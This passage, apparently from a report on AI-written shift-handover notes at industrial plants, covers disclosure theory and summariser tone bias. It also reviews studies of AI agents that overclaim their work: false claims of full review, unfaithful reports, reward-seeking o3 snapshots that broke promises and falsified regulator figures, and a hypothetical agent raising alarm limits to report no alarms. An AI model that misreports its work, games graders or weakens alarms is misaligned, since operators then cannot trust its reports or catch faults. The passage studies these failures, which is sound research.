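| 04:20 | Bearing alarm at 85 °C; operator slows pump to 80 percent, alarm clears |
| 06:00 | Bearing 80 °C; cooling flow above target all night |

Two accurate notes on that night might read as follows.

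> Cooling flow stayed above target all night. There were six alarms, and all have cleared. Operators adjusted the speed of pump B. The five scheduled readings of its bearing averaged 73 °C, 12 degrees below the alarm limit.

> Pump B's bearing reached its alarm limit twice, and operators slowed the pump each time. At 06:00 the bearing was at 80 °C, 14 degrees hotter than at 18:00, although the pump was running more slowly. Cooling flow stayed above target. Four door sensors had low batteries.

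An incoming operator would probably carry on as usual after reading the first note, but would want someone to look at the bearing after reading the second.

The calm note begins with the cooling flow, so a hurried reader comes to the pump last. Its average of 73 °C hides the fact that the temperature rose all night, and leaves out both peaks because they came between scheduled readings. The note compares the temperature with the alarm limit, whereas the other note compares the last reading with the first. "Adjusted the speed" is milder than "slowed the pump" and omits what the operators were reacting to. The count of six alarms combines two warnings about a hot bearing with four about flat batteries.

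A reviewer who checked the calm note sentence by sentence would find nothing false. The note might also pass a check for omissions, since it mentions the alarms, the speed changes and the bearing temperature. The other note isn't neutral either, because its opening line could lead to a needless shutdown if the bearing always runs this hot in summer. Every note has some emphasis, because something has to come first and a temperature means little without a comparison.

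### Accident, reward and intent

Perhaps nobody meant the note to sound calm about the bearing. The plant's template may put production first, and the program may average scheduled readings because an engineer once needed averages for a monthly report.

Slant can also enter through the source record. *Framing-Induced Vulnerability in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, across matched versions of Chinese news headlines, the wording changed how severe and how misleading four separately developed families of language models judged the news to be. If an operator logs "nuisance alarm again", a model may likewise treat the alarm as less serious than the temperature alone would suggest.

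A writer rewarded for calm or brief notes could produce the same note. Suppose supervisors rate the drafts, and developers adjust the model to earn higher ratings. If tired supervisors prefer short notes that require nothing from them, the model will tend to write them that way, although nobody asked it to leave out bad news. A shift leader whose manager praises quiet nights is under similar pressure.

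A writer who intends to mislead could also choose the same four sentences, perhaps because they know the bearing is failing but want to keep the pump running until the end of the month. There is separate evidence that AI agents sometimes misreport their own work, but a writer can slant a note without reporting anything false.

The incoming operator can't tell these cases apart from one note, but comparing many notes with their logs would help somewhat. A slant that comes from a template should appear on both quiet and troubled nights and disappear when engineers change the template. If notes turn mild mainly when a plain account would stop production, reward or intent is a more likely cause. To tell those two apart, an investigator would need to know how the writer came to write that way, for example which drafts the supervisors had rated highly.

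The remedy depends on why the note misleads. Engineers can correct a template and developers can change what they reward, but a writer who wants to mislead will look for another way.

### When silence is bad news

Economists have worked out how a sensible reader should treat a writer who has a stake in the reader's decision. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, describes a seller who can stay silent but can't lie, because buyers can check any statement afterwards. The seller has a box that holds up to 100 apples. If he says only that it contains at least six, buyers should conclude that it contains exactly six, since a seller with seven would have said "at least seven" and charged more. If he says nothing, they should assume the box is empty, so his best choice is to disclose the true number.

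The argument works for a bearing temperature too. Suppose the writer wants to avoid inspections, and the reader knows that the writer has the reading. A writer with the coolest possible reading would report it, so silence means the second-coolest reading or a hotter one. A writer with the second-coolest reading would then report it as well, to avoid seeming to have a hotter one. Repeating this step, the reader concludes that silence means the hottest reading. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reaches the same result for a salesman who holds several facts. The buyer assumes that anything withheld is very unfavourable, so the salesman discloses everything.

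If handovers worked like this model, banning false statements would be enough, without rules on what a note must contain. But Milgrom points out that the buyer in the model can verify even the claim "I have reported everything I know". The model also assumes that the buyer has time for all the facts.

In a second version, Milgrom drops the assumption about time, and the buyer can take in only *k* of the salesman's *N* facts. The salesman can then report the *k* most favourable ones. Suppose a note has room for 5 of 50 comparable temperature readings. An alert operator would assume that the other 45 are no better than the worst of the five, but couldn't tell whether they are slightly worse or dangerous. A strict length limit therefore helps a biased writer hide how bad the omitted facts are, even from a suspicious reader.

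Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asks why company managers withhold news, such as earnings forecasts, that they could release without reducing the firm's earnings. One explanation is that investors don't know whether a manager has any news, so a manager with a bad forecast can stay silent and look like one with no forecast. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* gives the example of a seller whose product tests are sometimes inconclusive. The seller announces good results and says nothing after bad ones, and buyers can't tell a bad result from an inconclusive test.

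Suppose a compressor vibrates too much on 20 nights in 100, and technicians have time to measure it on 60 of the 100, regardless of the compressor's condition. They find normal vibration on 48 nights and high vibration on 12. A writer who wants reassuring notes reports only the 48 normal results, so the notes for the other 52 nights don't mention vibration. On 12 of those nights the writer left out a high reading, and on the other 40 nobody measured the vibration, which was high on 8. When a note doesn't mention vibration, the chance that it was high is therefore 20 in 52, or 38 percent. An operator who would stop the compressor only above 50 percent keeps it running every time.

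If the operator knew that technicians measured the vibration every night, the operator could be certain it was high whenever the note left out the reading. If they measured it on 90 nights in 100, the chance that an omitted reading was high would be 71 percent, which is enough to justify stopping the compressor. The more regularly a plant collects a measurement, and the more widely its staff know this, the harder it is to hide a bad result by leaving it out.

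Readers of machine-written notes are often in the position of Dye's investors, because they seldom know whether the model received a reading that the plant recorded.

People may also read too little into missing information. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this in a laboratory game in which a sender could disclose information to a receiver or withhold it. Senders disclosed good news and withheld bad news. How much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to respond, and those expectations were accurate on average. Without repeated feedback, many receivers were not suspicious enough of missing information.

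Plant operators know their equipment better than the players knew the game, and might be warier. But they get poor feedback, because an operator finds out that a note left out bad news only if somebody later discovers the fault and traces it back to that night.

### Misleading a reader who knows the rule

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) proves that even a rational reader who knows exactly how the writer chooses words can end up acting as the writer wants more often than a full account would justify.

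"Bayesian Persuasion" gives the example of a prosecutor who wants convictions. Thirty percent of defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. An investigation that always found the truth would lead to convictions in 30 percent of cases. The prosecutor instead designs one that incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones, and honestly reports the result. Half of the people it incriminates are guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict, so the judge convicts 60 percent of defendants while knowing that only 30 percent are guilty.

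Frechette (2017) explains how Kamenica and Gentzkow's model differs from disclosure theory. In their model, the sender chooses a rule for sending messages before seeing the facts and cannot depart from it afterward. The sellers in Grossman's and Milgrom's disclosure models decide what to say after seeing the facts, and their statements can be checked.

Suppose that faults are present in 30 percent of shifts, that the operator inspects the equipment if the chance of a fault exceeds 10 percent, and that the writer wants to avoid inspections. Without a note, the operator puts the chance at 30 percent and inspects every shift. If the note always reports whether there is a fault, the operator inspects only in the faulty shifts, so the writer avoids inspections in the other 70 percent.

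Now suppose the writer says "steady" in every sound shift and also in a share *q* of the faulty ones. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the chance of a fault when the note says "steady":

P(fault | "steady") = 0.3q / (0.7 + 0.3q)

The operator does not inspect as long as this is at most 0.1. Multiplying out gives 0.3q ≤ 0.07 + 0.03q, so q can be as high as 0.07 ÷ 0.27, or about 26 percent. The note then says "steady" in 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.26 = 78 percent of shifts, and the operator inspects in none of them. Over 900 shifts the numbers come out whole:

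| | Sound shifts | Faulty shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Note says "steady", no inspection | 630 | 70 |
| Note reports a fault, operator inspects | 0 | 200 |

The operator estimates the odds of a fault correctly throughout. Of the 700 shifts marked "steady", 70 are faulty, which is 10 percent. Bayes' rule only requires the operator's estimates to average 30 percent over all shifts, and they do, at 100 percent in 200 shifts and 10 percent in 700. The writer can spread the estimates in any way that keeps this average, and marks as many faulty shifts "steady" as the operator will tolerate.

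The slanted note contains real information, but the operator does no better with it than with no note at all. A threshold of 10 percent makes sense if an inspection costs 1 unit, always finds the fault and prevents a loss of 10. Over 900 shifts, a fully informative note would lead to 270 inspections, at a cost of 270 units. The slanted rule leads to 200 inspections and 70 missed faults, which cost 200 and 700 units, or 900 in total. Inspecting every shift without reading any note would also cost 900.

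When faults are more serious, the writer can say "steady" in fewer faulty shifts. If a missed fault caused a loss of 100 units, the operator would inspect whenever the chance of a fault was above 1 percent, and the writer could say "steady" in only about 2 percent of faulty shifts.

The word "steady" could be true even in the 70 faulty shifts. A program might write "bearing temperature steady" whenever the hourly averages stay within a set band. If someone made the band wide enough to include every sound shift and 26 percent of the faulty ones, each such sentence would be true by the program's definition.

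### How well the model fits a summarising program

The hardest assumption for people to meet is that the writer sticks to the rule. A person who writes "steady" for 26 percent of faulty shifts has a reason to write it for a few more, and a reader who suspects this will stop relying on the word. Kamenica and Gentzkow think their assumption fits cases such as a school that adopts a coarse grading system or an agency that fixes a procedure for scoring hospitals. A summarising program with a fixed template and thresholds is similar, because its developers make the choices before the shift begins. A language model is less similar, because its wording for the same log may differ between runs and the vendor may update it without telling the plant.

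The model also assumes that the reader knows the rule, but few operators know what makes their summariser write "steady". This leaves them worse off. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that no other way of communicating with a rational reader gives the writer a larger gain, so the 78 percent in the example is the maximum for rational readers who know the rule. If an operator takes "steady" at face value, a writer could keep them from ever inspecting.

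Operators also have other instruments. Suppose a gauge looks abnormal in half of faulty shifts and 5 percent of sound ones. Under the 26 percent rule, an operator with this gauge would inspect whenever it looked abnormal, and would miss 35 faults in 900 shifts instead of 70. However, because a normal reading reassures the operator, a writer who knew about the gauge could say "steady" in 49 percent of faulty shifts. The operator would then miss about 66 faults, nearly as many as without the gauge, though the writer would avoid inspections in 74 percent of shifts rather than 78. Another instrument therefore helps most when the writer has not adjusted the note to account for it.

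The motive fits least well. Most summarisers are not designed to prevent inspections, and nobody has set their thresholds for that purpose. An accidental rule with the same effect can do the same damage, but without a motive there is no reason to expect the rule to sit exactly where the operator stops inspecting, and a template could just as well cause too many inspections.

### Do summarisers lean towards calm?

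The evidence on whether summarisers lean one way comes from news and shopping. There seems to be no similar test on plant logs.

Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*, used the AI features of the Chrome, Edge and Comet web browsers to collect 41,331 summaries of American news articles. Software rated the tone of each article and summary. On average, 35 percent of negative articles received a more neutral summary, while 9 percent of neutral articles received a more negative one. The browsers toned down anger in 56 percent of angry articles and introduced it in 2 percent of the others.

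Fear is probably the closest of these emotions to a warning in a plant log, and the summaries' tendency to reduce an emotion more often than introduce it was weaker for fear. They reduced fear in 21 percent of fearful articles and introduced it in 12 percent of articles without any. In Comet the two figures were almost equal, at 17 and 14 percent.

Edge's summaries were the most accurate of the three, with 88 percent of sentences fully supported by the article, but they also toned down anger most often, in 73 percent of angry articles. A factual check would not have caught this change in tone. Less anger may well improve a news summary, but an irritated log entry such as "third time this week, still not fixed" contains information that a milder version could lose.

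The same study shows how hard it is to infer a motive from a pattern. The summaries softened 41 percent of articles favourable to Republicans, but only 23 percent of those hostile to them. After reading examples closely, Xia and colleagues suggest that differences in how the articles expressed their opinions, rather than political bias, may explain the gap.

Smaller, older models sometimes made a text's tone more positive or more negative when they summarised it. For *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025) had four such models summarise 1,000 news interviews and 1,000 product reviews, and used another model to label each original and summary positive, neutral or negative. The label changed in 22 percent of cases on average, though some of these changes may be labelling errors. Among the interviews, 9 to 13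 percent went from negative to neutral, depending on the model, and 7 to 9 percent from neutral to negative. Hardly any switched between positive and negative. Among the reviews, the most common change was from positive to neutral.

These models mostly made strong opinions in the reviews sound ordinary. They did not consistently make things sound better. Making events sound ordinary would still be a problem in a handover note, because the reader needs to see which nights were unusual.

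Alessa and colleagues also studied emphasis by dividing each source text into thirds and measuring how similar the summary was to each part. On average the summaries were most similar to the beginning, and in about 6 percent of cases they were closer to the beginning than to the middle by a clear margin. A shift log runs in time order, so a similar bias would favour the evening over the early morning, when pump B's bearing was overheating. One of the 18 remedies they tested was to summarise each third separately, with equal space for each. None of the 18 helped in every case, according to UC San Diego's article about the work, *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*

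Summaries may be most slanted where accuracy matters most. Quan's *Soft Deception by Design* compared AI summaries of hotel reviews with the reviews themselves and found that the summaries were more positive on average. The gap was largest for hotels rated around 2.5 to 3 stars and close to zero for five-star hotels. It was also larger for hotels with few reviews. This is partly to be expected, because a summary can hardly be more positive than glowing reviews. But a plant summariser with the same slant would overstate the condition of poor equipment more than that of good equipment.

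A change in framing can affect decisions. In an experiment by the San Diego researchers, 70 people read either original product reviews or AI summaries of them. Those who read the summaries said they would buy the product in 84 percent of cases, compared with 52 percent for those who read the originals. The researchers deliberately chose summaries that drastically changed the tone, so the result doesn't show how much a typical summary affects decisions.

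In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested Amazon's AI summaries in a larger experiment with 278 people. Negative summaries influenced opinions of a product more than positive ones did. If operators respond the same way, an alarming note would sway them more than a calm one. The participants said they preferred customers' own reviews, but they often underestimated how much the AI summaries had influenced them. Operators may likewise be unable to tell whether a note has swayed them, so to find out, a plant should compare their decisions with and without the note.

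## Can a system be trusted to report on its own work?

A program that summarises a night's log usually describes what other people and machines did. If an AI agent both runs the equipment and writes the handover note, it has to report its own decisions, including the bad ones. Honeywell's agents in Abu Dhabi already made some operating decisions, though there is no sign that they wrote notes. People have the same conflict of interest when they report on their own work, as when the supervisor at Texas City initialled alarms that had not been tested. But an agent may work all night with nobody watching, and its training may have rewarded it for appearing to succeed.

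An agent can also get its own note wrong without any motive to mislead, because the mistake that spoiled its work can carry over into the note. Suppose it blames a hot bearing on warm weather when the real cause is a lack of oil. It won't add oil, and in the morning it will write that the weather made the bearing hot. To use invented numbers, say it makes a mistake like this on 5 nights in 100. If a separate program wrote the note from the log and missed one in five of these mistakes, the wrong explanation would reach the incoming operator on 1 night in 100. If the agent wrote the note and repeated nine in ten of its mistakes, that would happen on 4.5 nights in 100. A separate program built on the same language model might miss more than one in five.

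### Reviews that agents did not finish

The most detailed measurements come from software and office work. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents overclaim, meaning that they report work their own records show they did not do. Their test, OverclaimBench, gave twelve models five jobs, each requiring them to review 100 to 519 files and write a one-page report. Three jobs concerned computer code, one mathematical proofs, and one a software team's list of outstanding work.

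The jobs were long but feasible, and each of the eight commercial models could take in any whole collection at once. The researchers did not break any tools or put the agents under pressure, and they instructed each agent to explain what its review had covered. Each model did each job 20 times, except that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three coding jobs, which left 1,140 runs.

The researchers used an agent's transcript, a complete record of its actions and of the text its tools returned, to determine what it had read. A program identified the lines in each file that appeared in no other file, and the file counted as read if at least one of those lines was in the transcript. This standard is generous, since one line of a long file is enough. Files also counted if they were read by subagents, which are helpers that an agent can start and give part of the job to.

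By this standard, agents left at least one file unread in 774 runs, or 67.9 percent. Another language model, Claude Opus 4.8, then compared the report from each of these runs with the list of unread files. The researchers had it judge every run eight times, and it gave the same verdict each time for 91 percent of them. The judge was therefore consistent, but it could have been making the same mistake each time.

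| What the agent did | Runs | Share of all runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read something from every file | 366 | 32.1% | 32.4% |
| Left files unread and admitted it | 152 | 13.3% | 76.8% |
| Left files unread and did not mention it | 213 | 18.7% | 42.0% |
| Left files unread and claimed a full review | 409 | 35.9% | 58.2% |

Smyth and colleagues call a report on an incomplete review misleading if it hides the gap, either by not mentioning it or by making a false claim. Of the reports on incomplete reviews, 80.4 percent were misleading; 27.5 percent did not mention the gap and 52.8 percent contained a false claim. The rate ranged from 59 percent for Claude Opus 5 to 96 percent for GPT-5.6-luna. All 36 of Claude Opus 5's misleading reports contained a false claim, while 54 of Grok-4.6's 62 did not mention the gap.

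In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of 240 proof files and wrote that it had read all 240 in full. A true report can also mislead by omission. GPT-5.6-terra correctly wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" of a program, but it had not opened 85 of them. Compiling code (translating it into a form a computer can run) doesn't require reading it. In a control room, "acknowledged all 221 alarms" could mislead in the same way.

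Claims of a full review were unreliable in this test. Even if all 366 complete reviews included such a claim, it was true in only 366 of 775 reports, or 47 percent.

The researchers also planted one to four defects in each collection. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2 percent of them, about 1.8 times the rate for agents that had read something from every file. Most of the difference probably comes from unread files, since agents reported 83 percent of defects when they had seen all the relevant lines and 2 percent when they had not. The false claim did not cause the misses, but it does harm by removing the reader's reason to look again. The 1.8 ratio is approximate because it pools five jobs whose defects were not equally hard to find.

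Agents that admitted gaps missed 76.8 percent of the defects, the highest share of any group. An unusually large share of their runs came from the proof review, where defects were especially hard to spot. People reading these agents' reports at least knew that the review was incomplete. A plant that ranked agents only by how many defects they found might put the most honest ones last.

One planted defect resembled a bypassed safety device. An alarm was supposed to trigger an automatic response when a fraud-detection system fell behind, but the response was switched off. In one run, Claude Fable 5 wrote that it had read all of the roughly 100 files, but it had opened 78 and missed the alarm's file. In another run, it opened that file and still did not report the problem.

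Smyth and colleagues examined such failures more closely by giving a model one faulty proof to approve. When the model approved it, it had restated the faulty step in its correct form, as if it had recognised a familiar argument instead of checking the one it was given. An agent that knows a startup procedure well could similarly record the outlet valve as open because the procedure calls for it to be.

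In a separate experiment with six of the models, the researchers forbade agents from dividing the work among subagents in 600 runs and required them to do so in another 600. Requiring subagents reduced the number of incomplete reviews from 342 to 195, but the share of those with misleading reports rose from 81 to 94 percent. The total number of misleading reports still fell, from 276 to 183, because agents finished more reviews.

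The high rates partly reflect the design of the test. Smyth and colleagues chose large collections with scattered evidence because simpler ones did not reliably produce overclaiming, and they refined the jobs mainly by trying them on Claude Opus. Newer models have since come out. The results show that overclaiming is common on long, tedious reviews, but they don't measure how often it happens in agents' work generally.

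### False claims in everyday reports

In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) studied ordinary work instead of a designed test. They compared 435 reports that coding agents had written for programmers with the agents' records, and found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports (37 percent). A claim was unfaithful if it was false or went further than the records supported. Fifty-seven reports contained three or more such claims.

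Among 339 claims that users had challenged and the agent had then admitted were inaccurate or unsupported, 69 percent overstated success. Another 13 percent misreported observations, 12 percent gave faulty technical explanations, and 8 percent attributed evidence to the wrong object or version, with some claims in more than one group. The share for overstated success may be inflated, because users are more likely to challenge a repair that fails than a report that is too modest.

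Many of these claims accompanied real work. One agent sent off a software fix and reported that the live system was "deployed and healthy". A health check had passed, but on the older version, without the fix. A plant agent could make the same mistake by citing a pressure test from before a repair as proof that the repair had worked.

Yang and colleagues also built FaithDetector, a program based on the model GPT-6 Astra that compares each claim in a report with the agent's records. It reached 93 percent on a measure called macro-F1, which combines two quantities. Precision, P, is the share of flagged claims that really are unfaithful. Recall, R, is the share of unfaithful claims that the program flags. The F1 score is high only if both are high:

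F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

FaithDetector identified unfaithful claims with 90.9 percent precision and 87.0 percent recall, for an F1 of 88.9 percent. Its F1 for faithful claims was 97.2 percent, and its macro-F1, the average of the two, was 93.1 percent.

The published percentages imply that 484 of the 2,356 claims in the test were unfaithful. FaithDetector caught 421 of them, missed 63 and raised 42 false alarms. A program that approved every claim would be right 79 percent of the time but have a macro-F1 of only 44 percent, because its F1 for unfaithful claims would be zero. When the researchers simply asked GPT-6 Astra to find unfaithful claims, it scored 80 percent and caught 60 percent of them.

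This is a strong result for claims that the records can confirm or refute. The test left out claims with missing or inconclusive evidence, which may be the hardest to judge in practice. Yang and colleagues also warn that their labels and the detector may share errors.

Even a perfect score would not mean that the reports were complete, because FaithDetector checks only the statements a report contains. Suppose an agent closes the wrong valve, notices the falling flow and opens it again. The note "Cooling flow is normal and pump B is running" would pass, although it leaves out the most important event of the night. A blank note would pass too. Yang and colleagues point out that rewarding agents only for avoiding false claims would encourage them to leave things out.

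To find omissions, a checker would have to start from the source record instead and look for each important event in the note.

### What users notice

*Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) examines accounts from people who were unhappy with how agents carried out tasks they had given them. The researchers used a language model to search 163,487 Reddit posts and found 6,623 descriptions of such failures. In 10.3 percent of these, the agent had misreported its own actions. Including misstatements about its tools, its sources or the state of the files and systems it was working with raises the share to 17.3 percent.

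These are shares of complaints, so they don't show how often agents misreport. Mittal and colleagues also showed descriptions of 23 kinds of failure to 73 experienced users and asked which they had encountered. Their answers were unrelated to how often each kind came up on Reddit. Participants considered the more severe failures harder to notice, which suggests that complaints undercount them.

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 20,574 real coding sessions for moments when a developer objected to something the agent had done. There were 16,118 such episodes, and in 22.6 percent of them the agent had misreported its work. That share grew between February 2025 and April 2026, while the overall rate of problems fell. The growth was not statistically significant within either of the two types of coding tool studied, and part of it may come from a shift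 towards command-line tools, where misreporting made up a larger share of the problems.

### Why agents overstate their work

None of these measurements requires inferring intent. Smyth and colleagues compare a report with a transcript, and they count an overclaim whether the agent was careless, had lost track or was pursuing a reward. The cause does matter for preventing overclaims, and there is some evidence for each possibility.

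A careless agent might stop early and then write the report that usually follows a finished job. The corrected proof steps fit this explanation, since the model described the document it expected. If carelessness were the only cause, agents should sometimes report less work than they did. OverclaimBench can't show whether this happens, because it did not check reports from agents that had read every file.

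An agent may also misreport its work because it has lost the early part of its context and no longer knows what it skipped. Tang and colleagues attributed only 4.3 percent of all episodes to lost context, but they could not determine the cause in 48 percent of the cases of misreporting. The commercial models in OverclaimBench left files unread even though they had room for all of them. Limited room may matter more in a plant, where an agent on a twelve-hour shift would meet far more data than it could hold and would have to rely on summaries of its own earlier work. Similarly, an agent that uses subagents may know only what they reported. Smyth and colleagues cite Anthropic's acknowledgement that Claude Opus 5 can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them.

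The third explanation is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks, an automatic grader scores the results, and developers adjust the model towards whatever scored well. If the grader scores only the final report, a confident claim of success may score as well as actual success, and an honest admission of failure may score worse. According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI has blamed false claims by its o3 model on graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful.

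Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested whether a model's honesty depends on what it believes a grader rewards. They used snapshots of o3 from early and late in a training run that included no safety training. They trained one copy of each snapshot on invented documents in which the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs but OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. Another copy learned the reverse. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needed to finish its coding task.

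| Snapshot of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The belief's effect grew from 16 percentage points to 78 over the training run. The late snapshot had already broken the promise at close to the 87 percent rate before it learned anything from the documents, so most of the difference came from the belief that honesty was advantageous. In a second test, closer to a plant's paperwork, the agent faced bad consequences unless it falsified figures in a report to a regulator. The belief again had a small effect on the early snapshot and a large one on the late snapshot.

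This is the best evidence that training can make honest reporting depend on reward, because the behaviour changed when the researchers changed the belief. But it comes from one training run, short tasks and snapshots that OpenAI did not release in that form, and the experiment did not measure what agents leave out of ordinary reports.

Training could lead a model to overclaim without teaching it to please its grader. If the training tasks were so easy that the model always finished them, "I reviewed every file" would always have been true, and nothing would have taught the model not to write it when work was unfinished. Smyth and colleagues also suggest this explanation but did not test which one is right. They report that OpenAI responded to o3's false claims by training on impossible tasks and rewarding admissions of failure. The later GPT-5.6 models still gave misleading reports on 94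 percent of their incomplete reviews, so that remedy did not carry over well to long jobs that were possible but tedious.

### From coding agents to plant agents

The closest evidence from industrial equipment is thin. *AssetOpsBench* (2025) is a set of maintenance tasks for AI agents that draws on work orders, lists of known faults and readings from a group of chillers (large machines that cool buildings). In a later public trial of *AssetOpsBench*, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored higher than the other three models listed, but the organisers named "hallucinated completion" on complex tasks as its main weakness. None of the four reached the organisers' threshold for real use. GPT-4.1 is now an old model, and the trial did not test handover notes.

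The rates from coding probably won't apply to plants, because they depend heavily on how often agents leave work unfinished. In OverclaimBench, 68 percent of reviews were incomplete and 80 percent of those had misleading reports, so 55 percent of all reports were misleading. If a plant agent left its checks unfinished on only 5 percent of shifts but misreported those shifts just as often, 4 percent of its notes would be misleading, or about 29 a year with two shifts a day. A plant would need to measure both rates for its own agent.

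Plants also have an advantage over the settings in these studies, because sensors record the effects of an agent's actions whatever the agent writes. If the agent writes that it restarted a pump and the flow recovered, a reader can check that against the flow meter's history. A false claim of physical success should therefore be easier to catch in a plant than in a software project, provided that a sensor covers the equipment and somebody looks at its data.

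Sensors are much less useful for verifying an agent's claims about what it checked. If an agent writes "Reviewed all overnight alarms, none needs action", only its transcript can show whether it read the alarms, because reading them doesn't change a temperature or a flow rate. Agents often got this kind of claim wrong in OverclaimBench, and a tired incoming operator would be glad to accept it.

Sensors are a weaker check on an agent's notes if the agent can change the alarm settings. Suppose it has permission to reduce nuisance alarms and raises the alarm limit for pump B's bearing from 85 to 95 °C. If the bearing then reaches 90 °C, the agent can truthfully write that there were no bearing alarms. The temperature history still shows the problem, but no alarm prompts anyone to look at it. If the agent can also edit the logs, a match between the note and the logs proves little, because both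 may contain the same mistake.

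## Can operators still check a note against the logs?

An incoming operator who doubts a sentence in a handover note can check it against the event log. If the note mentions a bearing alarm at 01:10 and the log has no such entry, the operator has probably found a fabrication. With an omission, there is no sentence to check. *For the record*, a review of software that turns speech into medical notes, says omissions may be particularly hard to spot because the reader has to notice that something is missing, whereas most editing means correcting words on the page. To find omissions, the operator therefore has to start from the log, which is long.

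### Reading, sampling and asking

Suppose a twelve-hour shift leaves 4,800 entries in the event log. The handover note has 20 sentences and omits one event that matters, an operator's bypass of a high-pressure switch. Reading a log entry takes five seconds, and checking a sentence of the note against the log or running a search takes half a minute. The incoming operator will recognise the bypass if they see its entry.

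| What the incoming operator does | Time | Chance of finding the bypass |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the whole log | 6.7 hours | 100% |
| Reads half the log, chosen at random | 3.3 hours | 50% |
| Reads 100 entries, chosen at random | 8 minutes | 2.1% |
| Looks up every sentence in the note | 10 minutes | 0% |
| Searches for disabled protections and reads the six results | 1 minute | 100%, if somebody recorded it |

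Random sampling is a good way to estimate how common something is, but it is unlikely to find one particular entry. It is more likely to find a fault that was recorded several times. If 14 of the 4,800 entries concerned the same sticking gauge, a sample of 100 would have a 26 percent chance of including at least one. But the operator would probably think little of a single entry and would need to see several.

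Looking up every sentence of a note in the log is a good test for fabrications, but it uncovers an omission only if the operator happens to notice the missing event nearby. If each of the 20 lookups brought up ten different entries, the operator would see 200 entries, or 4.2 percent of the log. The chance of seeing an omitted event might be somewhat higher than that, since related events often happen close together.

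A search for disabled protections works much better because operators can decide to run it from their knowledge of the plant, without relying on the note. It can also find more than reading the night's entire log would. If somebody bypassed the switch three days ago, none of the 4,800 entries records it, but a list of currently disabled protections would include it.

An operator with ten minutes could ask roughly ten such questions. Suppose seven in ten important omissions fall under one of them, and the search finds nine in ten of those. The operator would then find 63 percent of important omissions, compared with 2.5 percent from reading random entries for the same ten minutes. These shares are invented, but the gap is so wide that even badly chosen questions would usually uncover more omissions than random reading.

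A question can't help if nobody thinks to ask it or nobody recorded the answer. For example, a list of active alarms would not have revealed the failed alarm at Texas City.

### What readers do with a summary

No one seems to have published a count of how often people who read a machine-written summary open the records behind it. A small study presented in 2026 comes closest for machine logs. Ekström, Rhedin Stam and colleagues, in *From Logs to Lessons*, observed eight engineers at Volvo Cars as they tried to locate five real faults in car software. The log files ranged from 8 to 727 megabytes. For each fault, one engineer had summaries written by OpenAI's GPT-4o and another worked without them. Afterwards the engineers rated their workload on a standard questionnaire scored from 0 to 100.

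| Median score | With summaries | Without summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Overall workload | 63 | 58.5 |
| Mental demand | 80 | 70 |
| Time pressure | 40 | 30 |
| Effort | 65 | 30 |
| Frustration | 20 | 30 |

With only five sessions on each side, any of these differences could be due to chance. The engineers' behavior is more informative. Most read the summary once, near the start, then worked from the raw logs. Several opened the log first, and some needed a reminder that they had a summary. One engineer thought a poor summary would do little harm: "If it isn't, then I need to do my job anyway."

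The engineers in the study knew that something was wrong, had an hour to find it and could not finish the job from the summary alone. An incoming operator who reads that the night was quiet has no known fault to look for, and also has to run the plant. The study is therefore good evidence that experts will read logs when they have a reason to, but weak evidence that they would check a reassuring note.

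It also offers some support for asking targeted questions. Even without a summary, the engineers rarely read a whole log. They searched for keywords suggested by their experience and read the parts that matched. Those who had the tool summarize a filtered log found the new summary more useful than the original one, which included many irrelevant details. One engineer complained that the software treated everything as "more or less equal to everything else".

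Omissions are hard to find even when a reader is looking for them and has the source at hand. In *CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026), clinicians compared medical summaries with the source texts and, working unaided, found 50.4 percent of the omissions. They spent about 8.4 seconds on each source sentence. At that pace, reading 4,800 log entries would take 11.2 hours, though most log entries are shorter than a sentence in a medical record.

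That test had only three readers, all co-authors of the paper. Some omissions they missed may also have been matters of opinion, because two clinicians who labelled the same documents did not always agree on what a summary should have included. But if operators recognised only half the important omissions they saw, every chance in the first table would be halved, and even someone who read all 4,800 entries would miss the bypass half the time.

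*One note in three* (2026), a study of software that writes up medical appointments, cites a vendor's preprint by Bergman and colleagues that reports a larger gap. Clinicians working on their own found errors in 6.2 percent of a set of AI-written notes, while the vendor's automated reviewer found errors in 24.4 percent of the same set. If the automated reviewer was right every time, the clinicians missed about three quarters of the faulty notes. But some of the errors it reported may have been trivial or wrongly flagged, and the vendor has an interest in making human checking look weak.

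Human review can work well when the reviewer knows what happened. *For the record* reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6 to 7.8 percent. Many such errors are wrong words, which are easy to spot, and a doctor who reviews the note has usually just seen the patient. At a plant, only the outgoing operator has that advantage. A check for omissions is therefore most useful before that operator goes home, even though it comes at the end of a long shift. In one simulation in the review, clinicians needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft.

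### Automation bias and lost practice

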